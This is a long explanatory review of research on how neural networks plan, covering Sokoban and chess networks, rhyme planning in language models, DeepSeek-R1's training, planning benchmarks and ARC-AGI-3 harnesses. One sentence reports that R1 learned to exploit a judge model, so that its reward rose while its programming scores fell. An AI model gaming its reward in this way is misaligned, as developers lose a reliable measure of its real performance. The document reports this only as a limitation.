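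They ran that last test on simple, hand-made levels. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and measured how often an intervention worked. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Write *h* for the activations, *p* for the weights and α for the reading the researchers want. The smallest change that produces this reading is

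*h′* = *h* + (α − *h*·*p*) · *p* / |*p*|²

Suppose two activations are 1 and 2, and a probe for "this box will go up" has weights 2 and 1. The probe's reading is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2, or 4. To raise the reading to 10, the formula changes the activations to 3.4 and 3.2. If the box now goes up instead of left, the network was using that information.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1 score, out of 100) | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
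|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the player will leave each square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the player will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target the player will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

(The F1 score counts both misses and false alarms.) The network's activations contain a lot of information about the player's route, but changing that information has little effect. The network seems to plan mainly in terms of where the boxes will go.

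The 49.3% probably understates how much the box plan matters. Many of the failed interventions would have pushed a box into an obvious trap. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that avoided such a trap, the figure rose to 82.5%. They also changed the activations for only one square at a time, which left the rest of the old plan in place. Once they stopped intervening, the network usually returned to a better plan.

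The box probe could predict movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, excluding the first five steps of each level, when the plan was still forming. The plan became longer and more accurate as the network ran for more steps. Sometimes the player walked in a circle before making a push it couldn't undo, and the plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The network had apparently learned to delay to get more computing time, which would explain why forced waiting helped in Guez and colleagues' experiment.

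### Whether the Sokoban network searches

A network can hold a plan without having compared it with others. Bush and colleagues thought the process strongly resembled a search that runs from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues were more doubtful. They saw the network revise its plans but found no sign that it held several at once, valued each and kept the best. A probe for the value of a plan didn't work, and the levels where extra time helped weren't those where a standard search program had to examine the most positions. They had low confidence in this conclusion because the network might be searching in a way they hadn't thought to test.

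Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later worked out part of the procedure from the network's weights. Some of the numbers at each square form what they call *path channels*, one for each direction. A high number in the "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Small grids of weights, called *kernels*, connect the channels and encode how each action changes a box's position. A push to the right moves a box one square, so the kernel for that push extends the path one square to the right. Other kernels extend paths backward from the targets, and obstacles produce negative numbers.

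The kernels are part of a world model that the network learned in training. They also suggest that the dispute over search is partly about what the word means. The network extends possible paths and suppresses those that run into walls, but it doesn't list complete plans and choose among them as AlphaGo Zero's search does. The procedure also works to some extent on boards larger than the training grid. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's final output stage, which only fits that grid, with probes, and the rest of the network solved a 13-by-17 level.

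### Looking ahead in a single pass

The Sokoban network runs in a loop, whereas Leela's policy network chooses a chess move in one pass through 15 layers, which counts as pattern recognition by the strict definition. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that in some positions the network looks ahead during this single pass.

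They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Leela keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. If it prefers the knight move because of the checkmate that follows, its numbers for h4 should matter even though nothing happens there for two more moves. (Each player's turn counts as one move here, so the checkmate is the third.)

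To test this, the researchers altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that greatly changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced its numbers for one square with those from the altered puzzle. Patching the square of the third move in this way at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no obvious role in the puzzle, patching even the most influential one reduced the log odds by only 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

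Jenner and colleagues also traced some of the paths the information takes. A transformer moves information between positions through parts called *attention heads*. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. About 1.5 million numbers control how Leela's heads move information, and setting only the one for this link to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. When the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's square through the heads that matched the moving piece, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continue past the third move. A probe identified the square of the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe fitted to an untrained copy of Leela.

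All of this evidence comes from puzzles chosen because they probably require looking ahead, so it doesn't show how often Leela does so in ordinary games. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, although this depends heavily on the position.

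Leela learned from a search algorithm that plans ahead, but its training only rewarded it for matching the moves the search chose. The training didn't require the network to represent the third move in order to choose the first.

### When the network drops the right answer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move Leela would play if its computation stopped after an earlier layer. The study collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the right move but the final output was a wrong one. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

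The network still looked ahead on these puzzles. When the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them, they found the same patterns with somewhat smaller effects. But the last layers tend to favour safe moves, and 87% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the dropped solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering let Leela solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved.

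The network probably failed because it had learned from ordinary positions that caution works, and then applied that lesson where it didn't fit. Faulty training targets don't explain the failures, because when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that normally produces Leela's targets, it gave the right move 93% of its visits on average. The last layer is still very useful overall, since removing it lowers the network's rating from 2,268 to 1,670.

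This limits what anyone can infer from finding a planning mechanism in a network. Leela's look-ahead is one influence on its move, and a tendency learned from other positions can outweigh it. A bad move is also weak evidence that the network didn't look ahead. The result gives some support to the decomposition view, because Leela's external search does find these moves if it runs for long enough. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher after the right move than after the move it chose, so even a very shallow search comparing the two would usually have corrected the error.

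### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to end a line of verse with a rhyme, it picked the rhyme first and wrote towards it, rather than ignoring the rhyme until the last word.

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it answered with a line that ended in "a starving rabbit". To see how the model arrived at that line, they trained an additional network to break its activations down into *features*, each of which ideally responds to a single concept. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When Lindsey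 and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead and changed the words before the rhyme to suit it. They could also make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme, by inserting a feature for that word.

The intervention changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, which is good evidence that the model had a plan. But in *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that this evidence comes from a few examples on one model, and that outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model is private.

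Nainani and colleagues turned the idea into a general test. To count as part of a plan, a feature must represent a particular later word, and suppressing the feature early must change the next *token* (a word or part of a word), change something between that token and the later word, and remove the later word from the text. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed. The features for "habit" had an effect only when the model reached the last word, so the model seems to have improvised.

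The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. The model wrote a comma after the name of the list because it would need that "1" eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed. In other tasks, the model switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next. The test may have missed some plans, because it covered only enough features to account for at least 60% of each prediction.

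Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study) used an even simpler task. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. In that model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. In cases the middle-sized models got wrong, multiplying such features by five greatly improved the results, while boosting random features didn't. This meets their definition of planning, though only one word ahead.

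### Why the tests disagree

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that this kind of planning is universal. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with, for example, "pain", and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". Then they added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at the end of a new line that rhymes with "sick". Nearly all the models then rhymed the next line with "pain" about as often as they rhymed correctly without the change.

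This result alone doesn't prove that the models plan. Steering at the last word of the first line may only change which word the model has to rhyme with. The steering would work just as well if the model didn't use that word until it reached the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen found a very similar process in Qwen-3. Towards the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending become active, and the model retrieves the rhyming sound from the end of the first line.

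Maar and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme from the remaining words more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering, the models produced the new rhyme at a similar rate. Hanna and Ameisen ran a comparable test on Qwen-3 and found almost no effect. With steering on, the model was as likely to produce the new rhyme from its original line as from the line it had written under steering.

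The two tests measure slightly different things. Maar and colleagues steered with all the activations at a token, while Hanna and Ameisen changed only the rhyming-sound features that their search had found, and the search missed some. Maar and colleagues also compared their results with chance, so even a slight tendency would count as planning. Part of that tendency might come from subject matter, since lines that rhyme with "night" are probably more often about darkness, which makes "night" easier to guess.

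*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined the line break between the two lines, where Haiku's plan had appeared, in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of several sizes. In the largest model of each family, probes fitted to the activations there predicted the coming rhyme well. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

They then patched the activations at the line break with those from a line that ended differently, for example in "fear" instead of "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines rhymed with the other word, and most of the effect came from five attention heads. In the other models, the effect was close to zero. Patching the rhyming word itself still worked well in most of them, so those models took the rhyme from that word and made little use of the copy at the line break. Size doesn't fully explain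 the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B, one of the others, is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

This is the clearest support for the objection that probes find structure a network doesn't use. It defeats any claim about planning that rests on probes alone, but not the Sokoban and chess results, which also include interventions. Interventions have a weakness too. Ma and Rui note that information at the line break might matter only when a researcher puts it there. They used only five pairs of lines, and their results in Gemma-3-27B ranged from 40% to 90%, but Maar and colleagues found the same effect in that model with far more data.

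Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to do without probes. They compressed a model's activations into a small set of codes, then measured how much the code *a* for the text so far reveals about the code *b* for what comes next. The measure is *mutual information*:

I(A; B) = Σ p(*a*, *b*) log [p(*a*, *b*) / (p(*a*) p(*b*))]

Mutual information is 1 bit when each side has two equally likely codes that always match, and 0 when the codes are unrelated. The models' activations contained information about more distant tokens when the task required it, as in finding a path through a network, and mostly about the next token when the task depended on local grammar. They also contained information about correct answers that the model didn't give, which suggests that alternatives remain available. But mutual information measures only a statistical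 connection, so it can't establish that the model uses any of this information.

The studies suggest that open language models often prepare for a word that is very close, but more rarely for a particular word a whole line ahead. Steering changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 of Maar and colleagues' models, so "universal" describes planning for that choice better than it describes planning in verse.

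### How far the look-ahead reaches

The Sokoban network's plans are the longest in this evidence, but Sokoban makes long plans unusually easy to represent because a push has the same effect on every square. The steps in moving house, such as hiring a van and packing a kitchen, don't follow one small rule that can be applied repeatedly.

Even so, these results support the absorption view more strongly than behaviour alone could. The plans inside the Sokoban network guide its moves, and Leela looks ahead to some extent within a single pass. The results also count against the strongest version of the separate-capacity view, which holds that training a network for pattern recognition could never produce a world model. They count less against LeCun, who doubts that such training will produce a good model of the everyday world.

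Nobody has found a general planning mechanism in a language model. Maar and colleagues found that rhyming and answering questions rely on different attention heads. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the tasks that matter most to their training. If so, a model that plans its rhymes may not plan anything else, and each new kind of task may need its own examples.

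Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why the planning they found was so limited. In ordinary training, a language model predicts each word of text that somebody else wrote. If it fails to prepare for "accountant", the text supplies the "an" anyway, and the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on text it has written itself, should put more pressure on it to plan. Recent models have had much more of this training, so tests on older or smaller models may underestimate how much current models plan within a single pass.

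## How language models plan when they reason in text

During reinforcement learning, a language model continues from its own text, including its mistakes. The model works through a whole problem in writing, software checks the final answer, and training makes the more successful approaches more likely. Developers call models trained this way *reasoning models*. Much of their planning happens in this written work, called the chain of thought, which researchers can read if the developer lets them.

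### Learning to check and backtrack

The Chinese company DeepSeek described this kind of training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, on mathematics, programming and logic problems with answers that software can check. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning before its answer, but did not show it how to reason. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. DeepSeek rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and, separately, for following the template, but did not reward the reasoning itself.

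Training then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If *r* is an attempt's reward, its *advantage* is

*A* = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes every token in that attempt slightly more likely in future, and a negative one makes every token less likely.

This can spread a habit such as checking, even though nobody rewards the checking itself. Suppose the model checks its work in 8 of the 16 attempts and gets 6 of those right, but gets only 4 of the other 8 right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.775, and each wrong one −1.291. The average advantage is +0.26 for attempts with a check and −0.26 for those without, so training makes checking more common. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward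 equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

During training, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, and the model began to drop failing approaches and try others. But the word counts are a crude measure of backtracking, because they included "but" and "however". The use of "wait" rose most sharply at about the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, so the change may have been less spontaneous than it looks.

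Better evidence comes from how the finished model, R1, uses its text. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, it wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens for the easy ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It solved 61.8% of them, while GPT-4o, which hadn't had this training, solved 24.7% and wrote about 700 tokens per problem. On the high-school competition, taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single attempt. Unlike separate attempts, the steps in a chain of thought can use or correct earlier ones.

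### Search that people wrote

*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) let language models backtrack without further training. One of its tests was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. A player who starts by adding 10 and 13 is left with 4, 9 and 23, which can't make 24.

An ordinary program runs the search. It prompts the language model for possible next calculations, then prompts it to rate the chance of reaching 24 from the remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program keeps the most promising results and repeats the process for the next calculation. This is a clear example of the decomposition view, because the model supplies something like a policy and a value estimate, while people wrote the breadth-first search that uses them.

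GPT-4 solved only 4% of these problems with an ordinary chain of thought, according to *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023). The search improved the results significantly, but it needed about 70 partial solutions per problem and four calls to the model for each, or roughly 280 calls, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). People also had to divide the game into steps. That is easy when every solution consists of three calculations, but a mathematical proof or a house move has no obvious division.

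DeepSeek tried a more ambitious version, modelled on AlphaGo. It split answers into steps, used Monte Carlo tree search to look for good answers, and trained both the policy and the value estimate on what the search found. The same loop had worked well in Go and Hex, but DeepSeek couldn't get it to keep improving. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and when the researchers limited how far each branch could grow, the search sometimes got stuck on mediocre answers. They also struggled to train a value estimate that was accurate for half-finished reasoning.

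DeepSeek cautioned that its failure with tree search doesn't prove the method can't work. Tree search improved answers when it had a value estimate learned beforehand, and the company thought it could complement long chains of thought. But the training that succeeded was simpler than AlphaGo Zero's. It used no tree search and replaced the learned value estimate with the average reward of a group of attempts.

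### Whether the algorithm is added or learned

While R1 answers a question, the only added procedure is a loop that feeds each token back to the network until the answer ends. The network itself proposes steps, checks them and determines when to backtrack, without the hand-written rules that *Tree of Thoughts* needed. R1 therefore supports the absorption view, if that view allows the network to run many times. A supporter of the decomposition view can fairly reply that the loop is the short added algorithm. The two sides would then disagree mostly about whether to call the loop an algorithm, since both accept that it is simple and that training supplies the rest.

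The network may have learned much of its procedure by imitation. DeepSeek's base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked solutions, and DeepSeek found that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. To test whether such answers were necessary, the company applied reinforcement learning to a small mathematical model released in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on the high-school competition, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce the improvement without examples from another reasoning model, though it may still depend on people having written down how they solve problems.

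Learning by trial and error also requires a good enough base model. In DeepSeek's early trials, two smaller models repeated themselves as their answers got longer and barely improved. Imitation worked better for models of modest size. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's written reasoning scored 72.6% on the competition, while one of the same size that learned by its own trial and error scored 47.0%. The imitating model could carry out the procedure on new problems because it had copied the working as well as the results, whereas the searchless chess networks had copied only the results of a search.

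The larger limitation is that many tasks have no answer that can be checked reliably. When DeepSeek used another model to judge how helpful R1's responses were, R1 eventually learned to exploit that model's judgments, and its reward kept rising while its programming scores fell. DeepSeek considers it an open problem to extend pure reinforcement learning to tasks without a reliable check. Planning a house move is one such task. Training on mathematics might still help with planning the move if the habits of checking work and backtracking carry over from one to the other. Tests on planning problems give some evidence of whether they do.

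### Why testers disguise the words

A model can produce a good plan for a familiar task by remembering one. To make this harder, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) tests models on the kinds of problems researchers use to evaluate planning software. These include Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, the ordinary and disguised block puzzles that Kambhampati and colleagues gave to GPT-4.

Suppose a rule says that nobody can clean the floors until the furniture has gone. The disguised version might be that nobody can zib the trell until the morn has quaxed. The logic is the same, but a model that relies mainly on what it knows about moving house can no longer use that knowledge. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) says the purpose is to find out how much a model uses common-sense knowledge and how much worse it performs without it.

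A lower score on the disguised problems doesn't by itself prove that a model isn't planning. People would probably do worse too, since "furniture" is easier to keep in mind than "morn". The disguise also removes knowledge that a planner could legitimately use. A near-total failure, such as GPT-4's on the disguised block puzzles, is stronger evidence that a model isn't planning.

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and its results were very different. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of PlanBench's 600 ordinary block problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On a set of delivery problems, its score fell from 94% to 52% when the researchers disguised the words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports an even lower score, 37.3%, on block problems with freshly randomised names. One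 possible reason is that o1 had seen the original disguise in training, since it had been public for two years.

o1's performance also fell quickly as plans got longer. Fast Downward, a standard planning program, solved every disguised problem in about a quarter of a second on average, while o1 took more than a minute and often failed. By late 2024, reasoning in text had enabled language models to do some planning without the help of familiar words, but only in problems with a few blocks.

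### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that this progress would reach a limit. They compared reasoning models with similar models that lack the extra training, using puzzles made steadily larger by adding disks, blocks or other pieces. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but neither kind solved any of the largest. The researchers concluded that reasoning training lets models handle larger puzzles before they fail, but does not remove the underlying limitation.

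*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes that conclusion. It argues that the tests mistook a limit on how much a model can write for a failure to reason, and that the automatic scoring penalised models for not solving puzzles that had no solution. One of the two authors thanked Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, for doing most of the writing, but anyone can check the two objections independently.

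The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows why the length of the output matters. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *N* disks needs 2^*N* − 1 moves, but the rule for choosing each move is the same at every size. Suppose a model knows the rule but makes a mistake on one move in a thousand and never notices. It would complete 7 disks (127 moves) about 88% of the time, 10 disks (1,023 moves) about 36% of the time, and 12 disks (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. On a graph, this drop would look like a collapse in reasoning, even though the error rate per move stayed the same.

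The *Comment* therefore recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that generates the moves. It also notes that a solution's length is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. The Tower of Hanoi has very long solutions but requires hardly any search once the player knows the rule, while a puzzle with a short solution may require a lot.

The Apple researchers still had a point about reliability. People who hand a project to an AI system want all of it done, so a model that loses its place after a thousand steps has a practical weakness, whatever the cause. But a model could avoid many slips by checking its work or running a program, so this weakness shouldn't be treated as a permanent limit on planning.

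### Competing with planning software

Specialists in automated planning ran the most demanding of these tests. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new problems of eight types, and they later extended the study to models from 2026. The new block problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans take more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench. The models couldn't use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three leading planning programs for up to 30 minutes per problem.

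| Planner | Ordinary words: solved out of 360 | Disguised words: solved out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning software) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planning software) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning software) | 234 | 234 |

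Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best program is small enough that it could be luck. Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 block problems with ordinary words and 39 with disguised ones, which suggests that scores can vary by several problems by chance. Luck is much less likely to explain the difference between GPT-4.1, whose score fell to zero when the words were disguised, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose score fell by less than 6%.

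Gemini's chains of thought show that it often recognised four of the eight disguised problem types from their structure. It noticed, for instance, that a puzzle about pushing things around a grid was Sokoban. In such cases it could have recalled a suitable method. But it never identified the other four types, and its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 for the types it recognised and from 141 to 134 for those it didn't. Recognition therefore doesn't account for most of its success.

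Solving a planning problem also doesn't always require much search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often started by putting every block on the table, an easy method that the test allowed because it accepted valid plans of any length. The models did especially well where the same actions recur in a pattern. All three of the newest models matched or beat every planning program on making sandwiches (Childsnack) and tightening nuts (Spanner). They did worse in Sokoban, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22, and in Rovers, where Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

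The planning programs also used far less computing power, typically taking seconds on a single processor core, while the models needed large clusters of specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues add that planning software still has a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan. Gemini wrote much longer chains of thought when the words were disguised, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, so the familiar words had evidently reduced the amount of reasoning it needed.

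Even with these reservations, the study is bad news for the claim that language models only retrieve plans. DeepSeek's results are also informative because the company described its training. R1 had practised on mathematics, code and logic problems, and it solved 93 long planning problems without recognisable words. The planning that researchers found inside single passes seemed to develop separately for each task, but checking and backtracking in text appear to carry over more widely. (The logic problems may have included some planning puzzles, so the transfer could be smaller than it looks.)

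### Games without instructions

Corrêa and colleagues gave every planner a full list of actions and their effects, so the models never had to work out the rules. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, also tests whether a player can work them out. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can try a few keys or clicks. The player isn't told what the actions do or how to win, and has to experiment, form a model of the game, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games contain no words or numbers, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games.

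The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished it on their first attempt. The claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games is based on this test, so it doesn't mean that a typical person finishes them all.

The AI scores higher when it finishes a level in fewer actions. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions for a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap so that a lucky shortcut doesn't count too much. For example, an AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero.

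At launch, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a game with five levels, a model would score almost 7% if it completed only the easy first level and did so as efficiently as a person. The models had no trouble with the grid itself. When researchers added a scaffold, meaning ordinary software around the model, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another game. The scaffold supplied strategies that suited some games, so the programmers had done much of the planning.

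Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better with no game-specific help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two scaffolds, which the foundation calls harnesses. The standard one works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own method of managing context, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

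| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted on OpenAI's launch page, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

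Some early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it had published this misleading comparison and points out that Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement and can't be due to the adapter.

### What the scaffold adds

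With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at no reasoning effort, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter. Adding this general-purpose software thus improved the score more than raising reasoning effort to the maximum did. The result supports the decomposition view less than it first appears to, because the adapter mainly lets the model keep more of its earlier work. It doesn't generate or evaluate sequences of actions, and it contains no rules of the games.

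Astra could evidently plan well enough for these games already, but under the standard harness it kept losing or failing to record what it had worked out, which could lead it to repeat work. In games Astra solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, which fits this explanation.

Astra's training may also explain part of the gap. OpenAI designed the adapter's features for its own models and may have trained Astra to rely on them, which would make the standard harness unfamiliar. In MuZero, a network trained with one kind of search similarly did badly with another. ARC Prize didn't test the adapter's features one at a time, and outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves.

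Scaffolds therefore differ in what they add. LLM-Modulo adds a reliable checker, *Tree of Thoughts* adds search, the scaffold that helped Opus 4.6 added human strategies, and the adapter adds memory. Forecasters need to distinguish these additions, rather than treat them all as "algorithms", because memory is easy to build and useful for almost any task, whereas a checker or a strategy has to suit the task.

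In another experiment, Astra wrote much of the missing software itself. The foundation gave it a sandbox for running code, and it produced maps of the board, search programs and planners for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, added others for combat and the guards' patrols, and then wrote one to check its predictions against what happened. This approach avoided the inefficiency that worried Byrnes, and it resembles the search over programs that Chollet proposed.

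The boundary between added and learned algorithms can also shift. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how chain of thought began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, and how OpenAI later built it into o1. The foundation expects the best general ideas from scaffolds to be built into models in the same way. If so, the decomposition view may describe how engineers first get a planning ability to work, and the absorption view how that ability later becomes part of the model.

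Astra's results are harder to explain for supporters of the separate-capacity view, who had doubted that a trained network could build a reliable world model in an unfamiliar situation or find its own goals. Astra worked out the rules and goals of new games on its first attempt, with little feedback before the end of a level. MuZero, by contrast, had failed at *Montezuma's Revenge* because the game's rewards were sparse. ARC Prize judged that Astra had met the test of building causal world models efficiently.

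They can still question how new the games were to Astra. OpenAI hasn't shown that Astra's training contained nothing similar, and the foundation warns that developers could generate millions of lookalike games. It has reason to worry, because Google's Gemini 3 once used the colour codes from the earlier ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned them. The private games reduce this risk but don't remove it.

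The games are also more predictable than most real-life tasks. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, nothing changes while the player thinks, and every level has a definite end. In a house move, by contrast, the removal firm may cancel, or the family may decide halfway through packing to keep the piano. The foundation designed each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could keep a plan on track for a month.

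## Whether long plans differ in kind from short ones

A system that can keep a plan on track for 20 minutes may still fail at one that lasts a month, and people disagree about why. The *accumulation hypothesis* is that a long task is many short steps in a row, so a system that does each step reliably enough will finish. The *new-demands hypothesis* is that long tasks require things that short ones don't, such as remembering what happened weeks ago, choosing sub-goals, recovering from mistakes and learning from delayed results. A family moving house could fail in the first way by losing the one box, out of sixty, that holds the keys, or in the second way by not realising that it needs a van.

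If long tasks are harder only because errors accumulate, systems that get better at short tasks should also become able to do long ones without a new kind of machine. That would fit both the decomposition view and the absorption view. If long tasks also require abilities that short ones don't, the separate-capacity view could still be right about long projects, however well language models now do on puzzles and games.

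### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, and one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is *p*^*n*. Half of all runs have failed by the step at which *p*^*n* equals 0.5, which is

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Success per step | Half of runs have failed by step | A fifth of runs have failed by step |
|---|---|---|
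| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes errors ten times rarer and the achievable task ten times longer. On a test of single steps, that rise looks trivial, so such tests can make progress seem to be slowing to a stop when it isn't.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models carry out a plan when they don't have to make it themselves. Each model got a table that pairs words with numbers. Every turn, the prompt listed which words to look up, and the model had to add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. A model can therefore fail at a long task without being bad at planning.

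Accuracy per step also fell as a run went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. One reason was that models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained their own mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models didn't, and they could carry out much longer tasks.

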